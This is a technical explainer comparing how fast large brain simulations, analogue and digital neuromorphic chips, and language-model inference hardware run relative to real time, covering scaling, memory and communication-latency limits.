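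The largest of the four networks ran on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes with 11.2 million cores. The computation took about 2,900 seconds, but they do not report how much biological time it covered or how long each simulation step was, so its speed relative to life is unknown. It ran about 2,900 times slower than life if it covered one second, or about 50 times slower if it covered a minute.

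| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Neuron model | Seconds of computing per biological second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | Fugaku | hundreds of compartments | up to 32 |
| Digital Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | one voltage | 65 to 118.8 |
| Macaque visual areas | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | 32 GPUs | one voltage | about 15 |
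| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes of LineShine | one voltage | unknown |

The macaque model is the easiest to compare with the microcircuit, because it represents each of its 32 areas by one square millimetre of cortex and gives each area its own GPU. One GPU runs the microcircuit 3.7 times faster than life, while 32 GPUs run the 32 connected patches 15 times slower than life, a 55-fold difference. Adding a GPU for every patch did not keep the speed constant. The connections between patches are not the only reason, because the GPUs were also older and each patch had about 1.7 times as many neurons and 2.5 times as many synapses as the microcircuit.

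### Larger rather than faster

Weak scaling (a larger network on a larger machine) and strong scaling (the same network, finished sooner) each have a measure of efficiency. If $T_1$ is the time on a small machine and $T_N$ the time on one $N$ times as large, the efficiencies are

$$E_{\text{weak}} = \frac{T_1}{T_N} \qquad\qquad E_{\text{strong}} = \frac{T_1}{N\,T_N}$$

Both are 100% in the ideal case.

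CerebroSim's weak scaling is very good. On 144 nodes, Feng and colleagues simulated slightly less than 1% of the brain, and the computing took about 2,900 seconds. On 18,432 nodes, 128 times as many, they simulated the whole brain in about the same computing time, so the extra nodes allowed a larger simulation but not a faster one. The efficiency was 91%, including the time spent waiting for messages.

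This works because a neuron has about as many synapses in a large brain as in a small piece of it, so each node's workload stays the same as more nodes are added. Jun Igarashi and colleagues in Japan found the same with MONET, a simulator that ran 45 billion neurons on Fugaku. RIKEN, the institute that operates Fugaku, reports that computing time stayed nearly constant as the number of nodes grew by orders of magnitude.

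Weak scaling is never quite perfect. In *Digital Twin Brain*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave each GPU 15 million neurons and increased the number of GPUs from 20 to 1,000. Communication took longer because each spike had to go to more GPUs. Computing time also rose, though the average GPU had no more work than before. Each step lasts until the slowest GPU finishes, and the slowest of 1,000 GPUs is likely to be further behind the average than the slowest of 20.

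Strong scaling matters for speed. The table shows Feng and colleagues' results for the whole brain and for parts of it. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Part of the brain | Nodes | Efficiency | Gain in speed | Neurons per node at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter | 576 to 9,216 | 90% | 14.4 times, on 16 times the nodes | 2.3 million |
| Half | 2,304 to 9,216 | 93% | 3.7 times, on 4 times the nodes | 4.7 million |
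| Half | 2,304 to 18,432 | 71% | 5.7 times, on 8 times the nodes | 2.3 million |
| Whole | 4,608 to 18,432 | 94% | 3.8 times, on 4 times the nodes | 4.7 million |

The half-brain simulation ran only 53% faster when its nodes doubled from 9,216 to 18,432. Feng and colleagues explain that computation no longer took long enough to cover the time spent on communication. A node normally sends and receives messages while it computes, so transfers add no time as long as the computing takes longer. With half as many neurons per node, the computing takes half as long, and the nodes begin to wait for messages.

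The quarter-brain on 9,216 nodes had just as few neurons per node and still reached 90%. The half-brain probably did worse because twice as many nodes had to exchange spikes, so the problem comes from the number of nodes as well as the small number of neurons on each.

The whole brain's impressive 94% doesn't show that a human-sized network could run as fast as life, because the run started from a very slow speed and every core had plenty of work. Even on 18,432 nodes, each core simulated about 7,700 neurons. The Graphcore system had 13 neurons per core when adding more processors made it slower. Spreading 86 billion neurons that thinly would take 6.6 billion cores, nearly 600 times as many as in the LineShine run, and they would all have to exchange spikes in time.

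The mouse cortex model has little more than one neuron for each of Fugaku's 7.6 million cores. It still runs up to 32 times slower than life, and more cores would help only if the program divided single neurons among them. Arkhipov told GeekWire that a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku at the same level of detail. But each core would have several hundred neurons to update. If the computing time grew in proportion to the number of neurons, one second of activity would take about six hours to simulate.

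### Where the time goes

In its fastest full run, the Digital Brain needed 65 milliseconds for every simulated millisecond. Travel time accounted for almost none of this, since a message on a modern network takes about a microsecond. Arithmetic speed wasn't the limit either. Each GPU can do about 9 trillion operations a second, but it did only 2 to 3 billion, about 0.03% of that, when adding up incoming spikes. The spikes affect neurons scattered across memory, and the GPU spends most of its time fetching those neurons' data. The two supercomputer simulations used somewhat more of their hardware's capacity overall. CerebroSim ran at 24.44 quadrillion operations a second, about 1.1% of its nodes' theoretical maximum, and the mouse cortex ran at about 1.7% of Fugaku's rated speed.

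The Digital Brain wouldn't run much faster with fewer spikes. A straight line through its run times at 7 and 30 spikes a second gives about 49 seconds at zero spikes. The line is a rough guide, since it misses the middle measurement by 5 seconds, but it suggests that three quarters of the run time at 7 spikes a second goes on work that has to be done even when neurons are silent.

The brain's uneven wiring slows the simulation further. The Fudan group divides the brain into blocks 3 millimetres on each side, and some blocks have 35 times as many outgoing connections as others. GPUs with well-connected blocks send far more messages, and the others have to wait. The researchers put neurons that exchange many spikes on the same GPU, which cut the heaviest traffic between GPUs by up to half compared with filling the GPUs one by one. They also sorted the GPUs into groups and sent messages between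 groups through a relay.

In another test, Lu and colleagues built an artificial brain with as many neurons and synapses as the realistic one, but connected each block to only two neighbours. It ran much faster. The cerebellum is a natural example of a similar network, because its structure is regular and repetitive. Lu and colleagues' survey of earlier work lists a billion-neuron model of a cat's cerebellum that simulated one second in 0.78 seconds. A very large network can thus run slightly faster than life if its neurons have few connections and most of those are local, but a cortex has many connections, and a good share of them are long.

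### Memory decides the size of the machine

Synapses take up most of the memory in these simulations. The Digital Brain's GPUs have 224 terabytes of memory in total, or less than 5 bytes for each of its 47.8 trillion synapses. Lu and colleagues chose the number of GPUs mainly to fit the model into memory, and the whole-brain version of CerebroSim also needs at least 4,608 nodes to run.

CerebroSim saves memory in two ways. A conventional index has an entry for every neuron in the brain, including the many that have no targets on a particular node. CerebroSim leaves those out, which reduced memory use to 65% of the original in a test on 144 nodes. Like IBM's FPGA machine, it can also discard the synapses and recompute them from a random seed whenever a neuron fires, which reduced memory use to 21.8%. Recomputing them makes sense on a machine that uses 1% of its arithmetic capacity, but it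 rules out learning here too.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) also names memory capacity and the bandwidth between processors, ahead of raw processing power, as the main bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains. Forecasts based only on a supercomputer's operations per second will therefore be too optimistic about brain simulation. Igarashi, who has published projections for whole-brain simulations of mammals, emphasises that much of the work can be done in parallel, and Feng and colleagues cite him for the benefits of dividing it along the brain's own structure. Both points concern throughput, and parallelism does not shorten the time a spike needs to reach another node.

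### Messages too small for the network

Each node runs 16 copies of the program, called processes, each with its own share of the neurons. Most neurons are silent in any given step, so a process has little data to send. In CerebroSim, the average message is 357 bytes long and has to go to about 19,000 other processes. Supercomputer links approach their full speed only with packets of roughly 4 to 8 kilobytes, because every packet has the same overhead regardless of its length. A 357-byte message fills 4.4% of an 8-kilobyte packet.

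CerebroSim therefore sends messages in stages. A process puts all messages that share the next stop into one packet. The process at that stop takes out the messages it needs, sorts the rest by their next stop, and sends them on in new packets. The packets are fewer and fuller, but some spikes take a longer route. The best arrangement is a three-dimensional grid in which each process can send directly to all others along its three lines, so a message needs at most three hops. The whole scheme made CerebroSim 59 to 262% faster than it was with standard methods, in which every process receives every message and discards those it doesn't need.

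Full packets don't remove the limit on bandwidth. Suppose each process sends one average message to each of its targets in every step. A node with 16 processes then receives about 108 megabytes per step, and at its full rate of 200 gigabytes a second this takes about half a millisecond. If a step represents 0.1 milliseconds of brain activity, the simulation would be at least five times slower than life even if the computing took no time. (This is a rough estimate from averages and does not come from Feng and colleagues.)

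A step of 0.1 milliseconds is a reasonable guess. The average delay between a spike and its effect on another process is 75.7 steps, which would be 7.6 milliseconds. With steps of 1 millisecond it would be 76 milliseconds, which is much too long for an average connection in a brain.

### Delays give spikes time to travel

These delays leave time for the detours. In the microcircuit, the shortest delay sets how often the processors have to exchange spikes. But most delays in a whole brain are much longer, because many axons run for centimetres. A spike due in 75 steps can travel while the processors compute those steps, so they don't have to wait for it.

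CerebroSim uses this by sorting outgoing spikes by when they are due. In each step, it first sends the spikes that must leave immediately. It then uses the remaining time to send spikes for later steps, pausing when too many packets are in transit so that they don't delay the next urgent ones. A spike that arrives early waits at its destination until the step when it is due, so sending it early doesn't change the result.

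The Digital Brain has no such slack because its model leaves out synaptic delays. Every spike must arrive by the next step, even one that crosses the whole brain. While the GPUs wait for spikes to arrive, they can only add up those from their own neurons. Leaving out the delays makes the model simpler but removes the feature of real brains that would help the hardware most.

The machine must deliver each spike within the biological delay divided by the speed-up, so a faster simulation leaves less time. One hop between nodes on LineShine takes 1.07 microseconds. The table shows the time available and, in brackets, how many hops fit into it.

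| Delay in the brain | Speed-up 1 | Speed-up 100 | Speed-up 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 milliseconds | 100 microseconds (93 hops) | 1 microsecond (0.9) | 0.01 microseconds (0.009) |
| 1 millisecond | 1,000 microseconds (930) | 10 microseconds (9) | 0.1 microseconds (0.09) |
| 10 milliseconds | 10,000 microseconds (9,300) | 100 microseconds (93) | 1 microsecond (0.9) |

At biological speed, even the spike with the shortest delay could make 93 hops in time, so latency is no obstacle. At a speed-up of 100, a spike with a delay of 0.1 milliseconds arrives too late even if its target is one hop away and the processors need no time to compute. At 10,000, so does a spike with a delay of 10 milliseconds. If CerebroSim's steps are 0.1 milliseconds long, its average spike could make one hop in time up to a speed-up of about 7,000, or three hops up to about 2,400. Adding nodes would not raise any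 of these limits.

One way around the problem is to keep neurons with short delays between them on the same node, where messages travel faster, and send only long-range spikes across the network. Golosio and colleagues propose something similar for a realistic cortex, with direct messages between nodes that hold neighbouring tissue and collective exchanges for long-range connections. This would help a lot at moderate speeds. But the cortex is a continuous sheet, and wherever a program divides it between nodes, some neurons on one side have close neighbours on the other. In CerebroSim, the shortest delay between two processes is a single step.

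Grouping spikes into packets also gets harder at higher speeds. A process fills its packets by combining spikes that are due at different times, and it can combine fewer when it has less time before they are due. The number of spikes per second of computing time rises in proportion to the speed-up, so the network has to carry more spikes, with fewer in each packet.

### Brain-sized is not brain-accurate

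None of these networks is a copy of anyone's brain. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex, whom Tangermann quotes, accepts that simulations can be as large as a brain but says "we can't make simulations of the brain". Arkhipov similarly warned GeekWire that a supercomputer can run a model that is incomplete or wrong.

The Digital Brain uses scans of one man, the paper's corresponding author. The scans have 3-millimetre blocks, which are too coarse to show individual neurons. One block of cortex in the model holds about 830,000 neurons, and the scans give only an estimate of how strongly one block connects to another. The program then chooses at random which neuron connects to which, so the model lacks anything the man had learned that was stored in the connections between particular neurons. CerebroSim builds its network in much the same way.

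Lu and colleagues compared the simulated activity with the man's brain scans and found an average correlation of 0.93 while he was at rest. That correlation is weak evidence of accuracy, because the program had adjusted the strengths of the synapses to match those same scans. A visual task was a better test, because the researchers fitted the model only to the part of the cortex that first receives signals from the eyes and used it to predict activity in the rest of the brain. The average correlation fell to 0.53, and in the brainstem it was 0.35. They also did the fitting on a network of just 200 million neurons and reported that much larger networks produce very similar scans, so agreement with the scans is not evidence that the other 85.8 billion neurons do anything useful.

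These simulations leave out a lot of biology. The average neuron in the Digital Brain's cortex has about 1,000 synapses, though the researchers note that the real number may be as high as 10,000. The synapses in the Digital Brain, CerebroSim and the mouse cortex don't change through learning. The mouse model also lacks the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave, and its sensory input is crude. In the Digital Brain, time steps of 1 millisecond caused errors of about 5% in the neurons' voltages within one second, and the errors grow in longer runs.

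Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Arkhipov, consider the shortage of data a more fundamental limit than computer hardware. No method has yet recorded single spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The researchers also distinguish a simulation, which only has to match a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce them by the same internal causes. Nobody knows yet which biological details an emulation would need.

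If simulating a human cortex requires the detail of the mouse model, hardware becomes a serious problem again. The human cortex has about 21 billion neurons, some 2,300 times as many as the simulated mouse cortex. Even with perfect weak scaling, the simulation would need 2,300 machines like Fugaku and would still run up to 32 times slower than life.

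## BrainScaleS: analogue circuits that run about a thousand times faster than neurons

A group at Heidelberg University builds BrainScaleS chips, which give every neuron and synapse its own analogue circuit. This design avoids most of the spike handling and synapse look-ups that slow down digital simulations of cortex. The circuits' voltages and currents behave like those of a living cell but change 1,000 times faster, or 10,000 times faster in the first generation. The best digital simulation of the cortical microcircuit ran at 22.7 times biological speed. However, the Heidelberg chips hold far smaller networks, and their speed makes it hard to connect many of them.

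### A neuron made from a capacitor

Where a digital simulation calculates the voltage of a leaky capacitor, a BrainScaleS chip contains a real one. In the simplest setting, its voltage $V$ follows the same equation as the microcircuit's neurons, written here in terms of the circuit's parts:

$$C\,\frac{dV}{dt} = g\,(E - V) + I$$

where $C$ is the capacitance, $g$ the conductance through which charge leaks away, $E$ the resting voltage and $I$ the current from the synapses. Spikes leave the circuit as digital pulses. Pehle, Billaudelle and colleagues (2022), in *The BrainScaleS-2 Accelerated Neuromorphic System With Hybrid Plasticity*, stress that "no differential equation gets solved" while the network runs. The neurons have no time steps and don't wait for a clock. They all change at once, so a large network on the chip runs as fast as a small one.

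The circuit's time constant is $\tau = C/g$. *Surrogate gradients for analog neuromorphic computing* attributes the chip's speed to small capacitances and comparatively large currents. Take a neuron with a capacitance of 250 picofarads and a leak conductance of 25 nanosiemens (round numbers, for illustration):

$$\tau = \frac{250 \times 10^{-12}}{25 \times 10^{-9}} = 0.01 \text{ seconds}$$

A circuit with a hundredth of the neuron's capacitance and ten times its conductance has a time constant of 10 microseconds instead of 10 milliseconds. If the designers shorten all the other time constants, such as how long a synaptic current lasts, by the same factor, the circuit behaves like the neuron at 1,000 times the speed. Ten microseconds is still slow for silicon, since a 1 GHz processor completes 10,000 clock cycles in that time.

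### A year of activity in 53 minutes

Chipmakers normally cut a finished silicon wafer into separate chips. For BrainScaleS-1, the Heidelberg group left the 20-centimetre wafer whole and added a layer of wiring with about 160,000 connections between neighbouring chips (Schmidt, Montes and colleagues, 2023, *From Clean Room to Machine Room*). The 384 chips on a wafer together hold almost 200,000 neuron circuits and about 44 million synapses.

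In *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware* (2024), Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues ran a reduced version of the cortical microcircuit, with 7,712 neurons and 2.37 million synapses, on one wafer. At 10,000 times biological speed, the network went through more than a year of activity in 53 minutes, and its firing rates stayed stable. Its synapses could not change, so the network did not learn.

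The wafer handled 162 billion synaptic events a second. The four Graphcore processors handled about 22 billion (calculated from their published run), but on a network with over a hundred times as many synapses. Schmidt and colleagues assumed a worst-case power of 2,000 watts for the whole BrainScaleS system, which works out to 12 nanojoules per event, about the same as for the Graphcore processors. Even if the wafer produced all that heat, it would give off only 6 watts per square centimetre, so heat does not limit the speed here either.

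Preparing a run takes much longer than the run itself. Loading a network onto the wafer takes about a minute. After that, changing the weights and inputs and running 10 seconds of biological time takes about 10 seconds, although the network is active for only a millisecond of that. With this 10-second overhead, a run has to cover about three hours of biological time before the overall speed-up reaches 1,000 (calculated, not measured).

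### Learning

The synapses of BrainScaleS-1 can learn only by a rule based on the relative timing of spikes. *Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing* (2020) calls this inflexibility the system's main shortcoming. BrainScaleS-2 therefore has two small digital processors on each chip, which measure the analogue circuits and change the synapses while the network runs, following any rule a researcher programs.

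Pehle and colleagues describe an experiment in which a prototype chip with 32 neurons adjusted its synapses after the strength of its input changed. The slower of two such adjustments took 500 rounds of changes and half a second, which corresponds to more than eight minutes of learning in a brain. In another experiment, a small network modelled on a bee's brain steered a virtual bee back to its nest. Each flight lasted 200 seconds in the bee's time and 200 milliseconds on the chip. The researchers also improved the network by artificial evolution, running 200 generations of 1,000 bees each in about 12 hours instead of 448 days.

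The bee's surroundings also had to run 1,000 times faster, so the chip's own processors simulated them. Real surroundings are harder to speed up. The group also connected a chip to a robot that moved a light sensor with the kind of motor used in hard drives, but each swing back and forth took about 10 milliseconds, which is 10 seconds in the network's time. A task with naturally fast signals suits the chip better. *Real-time processing of analog signals on accelerated neuromorphic hardware* (2026) describes a spiking network that works out where a sound comes from, running entirely on a BrainScaleS-2 chip. The signals arrive at their ordinary speed, and the fast circuits provide precise timing.

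Brains take hours to make a memory permanent, and an hour of biological time lasts 3.6 seconds on BrainScaleS-2. *Multi-timescale synaptic plasticity on analog neuromorphic hardware* (Atoui, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) describes a chip programmed with a model of this process. The chip reproduced the results of a software simulation for four patterns of stimulation. The test used only one synapse, and the chip's processors were already a bottleneck. The simulation updated the synapse every 0.2 milliseconds of biological time, which is 0.2 microseconds on the chip, too short for the processors to measure the circuits and calculate a change. Atoui and colleagues found that steps of up to about 50 microseconds still gave the right behaviour. Learning on the chip depends partly on processors that work one step at a time, and larger networks would give them more synapses to update.

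### One circuit for every synapse

A digital core can update many neurons in turn, but an analogue circuit can simulate only one, because its voltage represents that neuron at every moment. The number of circuits therefore limits the size of the network.

A BrainScaleS-2 chip has 512 neuron circuits with 256 synapses each, or 131,072 synapses in total. Schöfmann and colleagues estimate that the full microcircuit, with 300 million synapses, would need more than 2,000 of these chips. Counting by neurons gives a similar number. Each neuron in the model has about 3,880 incoming synapses, so it would need 16 circuits joined together. A chip could then hold 32 neurons, and the model's 77,169 neurons would need 2,412 chips.

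Real networks rarely use all the available synapses. The reduced microcircuit used only about 5% of the synapses on its wafer. Schmidt and colleagues attribute the network's small size to the need to join circuits, the limited number of routes between them, and software that doesn't find the best layout.

*Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System* (Vogginger and Mayr, 2026) explains how fixed wiring wastes synapses. Spikes from up to 64 neurons travel along one shared wire, and a switch connects this wire to two whole rows of synapses at a time. Each synapse in these rows belongs to a particular receiving neuron and sits idle if that neuron needs none of the spikes on the wire. The wire needs enough rows for the receiving neuron with the most connections, so the other neurons leave many of their synapses in those rows unused. When the rows or the routes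 run out, the software has to drop connections from the model.

### Spikes between chips

Speeding up neurons means that more spikes must be carried each second and each must arrive in less time, as on a supercomputer. In BrainScaleS, both requirements are tougher by a factor of 1,000 or more. *Large-Scale Neuromorphic Spiking Array Processors* notes that, for this reason, the acceleration influenced most of the design decisions in the first BrainScaleS system.

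On BrainScaleS-1, spikes between chips on the same wafer travel directly through the added wiring, while spikes that enter or leave the wafer pass through FPGAs. Vogginger, Thanasoulis and colleagues (2026) measured this off-wafer route in *Characterization of Off-wafer Pulse Communication in BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System*. The link from one chip began to lose irregularly timed spikes at about 18 million a second. At 10,000 times the speed of life, that is only 1,800 per biological second, or 3.5 for each of the chip's 512 neuron circuits. A spike took 230 nanoseconds to get from an FPGA to the wafer, equivalent to 2.3 milliseconds in the brain. That is already too long for the microcircuit, where the average delay between two excitatory neurons is 1.5 milliseconds.

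BrainScaleS-2 runs ten times slower than its predecessor, so each spike has ten times as long to arrive. But the developers have not yet built a wafer of these chips, and spikes between chips have to pass through FPGAs. *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* (Ilmberger and Schemmel, 2025) reports measured delays of 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds between chips in a four-chip system. Most of this delay comes from circuits that look up addresses and pass data between parts with different clocks. As in neuroAIx, very little comes from the wires.

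At a speed-up of 1,000, a delay of 1.3 microseconds corresponds to 1.3 milliseconds of biological time. This is just short enough for the microcircuit's average excitatory connection, but too long for its average inhibitory connection, at 0.75 milliseconds, and much too long for its shortest connections, at 0.1 milliseconds. To deliver spikes on time over the shortest connections, the chips would have to slow down to a speed-up of about 80 to 110, assuming every delay has to be exact. Some networks may tolerate late spikes. Almost every spike would have to travel to other chips, because each chip has only 32 neurons and the connections between neurons are random. For this network, analogue circuits would therefore run at about the speed researchers hope to reach with digital hardware, and would need more than 2,000 chips.

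Ilmberger and Schemmel consider the delay acceptable because the time constants of real neurons are about ten times longer. They add that users can lower the speed-up within limits if the delay causes trouble, and that networks whose signals run in only one direction may avoid the problem altogether.

| System | Chips | Neuron circuits | Synapses | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainScaleS-1, one wafer | 384 | almost 200,000 | 44 million | 10,000 |
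| BrainScaleS-2, one chip | 1 | 512 | 131,072 | 1,000 |
| BrainScaleS-2, one full rack case | 24 | 12,000 | 3 million | 1,000 |
| BrainScaleS-2, planned | 120 | 61,000 | 15 million | 1,000 |

The planned system would add another 0.4 microseconds to the delay and would still have only a third of the synapses on a first-generation wafer. Communication uses most of the power. The 24 FPGAs that connect the analogue chips in a full rack case draw about 400 watts, more than ten times as much as the chips themselves.

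### Hala Point and the Darwin machines

The largest neuromorphic machines are digital, and their builders aimed for size and low power. Intel's Hala Point, delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses on 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and draws at most 2,600 watts. Intel claims it can run at full capacity 20 times faster than a human brain, and run smaller networks up to 200 times faster. Zhejiang University in China presented Darwin Mouse, with 120 million neurons, in 2020. Its Darwin Monkey, presented in 2025, has more than 2 billion neurons and 100 billion synapses on 960 chips and draws about 2,000 watts. The university has promoted both machines mainly for their size, and there seems to be no available figure for how fast either runs compared with a living brain.

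These machines fit so many neurons partly by giving each one few synapses. Hala Point has an average of about 110 synapses per neuron and Darwin Monkey about 50, compared with 3,880 in the microcircuit. Intel's factor of 20 can't be compared directly with the Graphcore system's 22.7, because each spike in a sparser network reaches fewer synapses.

### Mismatched parts and a fixed equation

Two transistors made to the same design are never exactly alike. In a digital chip this rarely matters, because a slightly weak 1 still counts as a 1. In an analogue chip, these differences give every neuron a slightly different time constant and threshold, which temperature and age shift further.

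The developers calibrate each neuron circuit in BrainScaleS-2, which has 24 adjustable analogue settings. Software measures the circuit's behaviour and corrects the settings until the behaviour matches the target. Each chip can run this software on its own processors, so calibrating many chips takes no longer than calibrating one. *Amortized Inference of Neuron Parameters on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) uses statistical inference to find suitable settings.

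Training can also compensate for a chip's flaws if it uses measurements from that chip. Pehle and colleagues trained a chip this way as an ordinary non-spiking network, and it recognised 98.0% of handwritten digits correctly. The same network, with equally coarse weights, scored 98.1% on a conventional processor. This is good evidence that mismatch does little harm when training can compensate for it. Copying a particular brain would be harder, because the synapses would have to keep their original strengths, and a synapse on the chip has only 64 possible strengths.

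The other objection is that the neuron's equation is built into the silicon. To run the microcircuit on BrainScaleS-1, Schmidt and colleagues had to change its type of synapse, lengthen its synaptic currents and replace its random input with a constant one. They recommend trying out new networks in conventional simulations and using the wafer for long or repeated runs.

BrainScaleS-2 is more flexible. Its full equation has extra terms for the sharp upswing of a spike and for the way neurons become harder to trigger after firing, and users can switch both off. They can also join circuits into a branched neuron, with one or more circuits for each compartment. A neuron with hundreds of compartments, like those in the mouse cortex simulation, would occupy most or all of a chip, but it would run as fast as a simple one.

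## A language model generating one token at a time

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and each one depends on all the tokens before it. The fastest hardware of 2026 generates several thousand tokens a second with small models and several hundred with a leading model. As in brain simulations, most of the time goes to fetching numbers from memory and waiting for other chips.

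### Why generation is serial

A language model is a stack of layers. Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts), has 80 layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers that represents the current token, mixes in information from earlier tokens, multiplies the result by several large tables of weights, and passes it to the next layer. The last layer's output gives a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text, and starts again at the first layer.

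A language model can't start on the next token early, because the first layer's input is the token the program just picked. An 80-layer model therefore runs 80,000 layers, one after another, to write a 1,000-token answer. Reading a question is much quicker because all its tokens are already known, so each layer can process them together. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient LLM Inference* that the Chinese company DeepSeek used ten times as many machines for writing answers as for reading prompts.

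### The time per token

The weights of a large model don't fit in an ordinary chip's caches, so the chip has to read them from main memory again for every token. With only one user, reading the weights takes far longer than the arithmetic, so the shortest possible time per token is the size of the weights in bytes divided by the memory bandwidth in bytes per second. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* applies this rule to a phone with a bandwidth of 77 gigabytes a second. On that phone, a model with 8 billion weights of half a byte each can produce at most 19 tokens a second, which is close to what current phones achieve.

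Several chips can share the reading if each stores a slice of every layer. But each chip then computes only part of a layer's result, and the chips have to add their parts together before they can go on. If $W$ is the size of the weights, $B$ the bandwidth of one chip, $N$ the number of chips, $s$ the number of these synchronisations per token and $t$ the time each one takes, then

$$\text{time per token} = \frac{W}{N B} + s\,t$$

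As an illustration, take 70 billion weights of one byte each, chips with a bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second, and 80 layers that synchronise twice each, at 5 microseconds a time. (These are round numbers, not a real machine.)

| Chips | Reading weights (ms) | Synchronising (ms) | Time per token (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.75 | 0 | 8.75 | 114 |
| 8 | 1.09 | 0.8 | 1.89 | 528 |
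| 64 | 0.14 | 0.8 | 0.94 | 1,070 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1,250 |

Eight chips run the model 4.6 times as fast as one, but adding more chips, however many, would speed it up by less than another factor of 2.5. Giving each chip a different set of layers avoids most of the synchronising, but each token must still pass through every layer in order, so throughput rises while the time per token stays about the same.

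### Checking the assumptions

The example's bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second is that of the best GPUs with HBM3e memory. Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, has about 21.5 terabytes a second, judging by a comparison that Nvidia's competitor Cerebras made in a talk covered by Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). With eight Rubin chips, the time per token in the example falls from 1.89 to 1.21 milliseconds, so the model runs only 1.6 times faster with 2.7 times the bandwidth.

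Real chips often fall well short of their rated bandwidth. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured models with 7 to 8 billion weights serving a single user. Nvidia's inexpensive L4 card used about 81% of its bandwidth, while the much faster H100 used only 27%. At 27%, an 8-billion-weight model with two bytes per weight would take about 18 milliseconds per token on an H100 instead of the theoretical 4.8. The paper attributes the shortfall to the time the host computer needs to start each of the many small programs that make up a layer. The same kind of delay limited the speed of the cortical microcircuit simulation on a graphics card.

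A synchronisation time of 5 microseconds is optimistic for ordinary GPUs. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives about 10 microseconds for eight GPUs in one machine. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) derives a formula from the code of Nvidia's communication library, and the formula gives 15.2 microseconds for eight. With that delay, the eight chips in the example would need 3.5 milliseconds per token, twice as long as with a 5-microsecond delay. Specialised hardware can synchronise much faster. Davies and colleagues assume 0.2 microseconds for small groups of chips and 1.5 for large ones, based on other low-latency chips.

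The last row of the table is also optimistic, because synchronising takes longer when more chips take part. Erdil assumes that this time grows roughly with the square root of the number of chips, and that large groups have to synchronise four times per layer. In his model, Llama 3 70B with two bytes per weight runs fastest on 26 H100s, which produce at most 234 tokens a second. Adding more GPUs makes each token take longer, just as eight Graphcore processors ran the cortical microcircuit more slowly than four.

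For a large model at the best number of chips, Erdil finds that the time per token is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{(\text{layers} \times \text{latency})^{2/3}\; W^{1/3}}{B^{1/3}}$$

Halving communication latency cuts the time per token by about 37%, while doubling memory bandwidth cuts it by only 21%. Doubling a language model's number of layers, with each layer the same size, doubles the time, but doubling its weights without adding layers increases the time by only 26%. Erdil's simple model ignores long contexts and limits on network bandwidth, but its predicted speeds were within a factor of two of the fastest commercial GPU services of its time.

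### The fastest speeds of 2026

Keeping the weights in SRAM, the fast memory that chips use for their caches, removes most of the reading time. SRAM takes up far more silicon per bit than DRAM, so a model needs many chips or a very large one. Groq, a start-up whose technology and engineers Nvidia acquired for $20 billion in December 2025, chose many chips. According to Tom's Hardware, each chip holds about 500 megabytes, and a rack of 256 has a combined bandwidth of 40 petabytes a second, equal to that of about 1,900 Rubin GPUs.

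Cerebras makes each chip from almost a whole silicon wafer. Willison (2024) reports that the third-generation chip has 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of memory, with launch speeds of 1,800 tokens a second for a model with 8 billion weights and 450 for one with 70 billion. Cerebras's new CS4 system has three wafers per rack, and the company claims it generates tokens twice as fast as the previous system.

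Taalas, a start-up from Toronto, builds a model's weights into the chip's circuitry. Its HC1 chip can run only Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024. Taalas claims over 17,000 tokens a second for each user. Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, whose author has worked for Taalas as a contractor, confirms the speed. It also reports that the chip stores each weight in only 3 to 6 bits, which makes the model clearly worse.

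The table lists the fastest speeds for one user. The B200 figure comes from Intelligibberish's *Taalas HC1* (2026). Taalas, a competitor, says it took the measurement itself.

| Model | Hardware | Tokens per second | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Nvidia B200 GPU | 594 | Taalas |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Groq | about 600 | Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Cerebras | about 2,000 | Artificial Analysis |
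| Llama 3.1 8B, 3 to 6 bits per weight | Taalas HC1 | over 17,000 | Taalas |
| Gemma 4 31B | next-fastest public service | 870 | Artificial Analysis |
| Gemma 4 31B | Groq 3 LPX (Nvidia) | 3,431 | Artificial Analysis |
| Gemma 4 31B | Groq 3 LPX (Nvidia) | 10,996 | Nvidia |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, size undisclosed | Cerebras | over 1,000 | company claim |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, size undisclosed | Cerebras | up to 750 | Cerebras |

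The best independent result is 3,431 tokens a second, from a Groq rack running Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model with 31 billion weights. The test conditions somewhat favored the rack, which served one request at a time on a private connection while the other services were handling ordinary customers. The speed is still impressive, because the model was working with 100,000 tokens of context.

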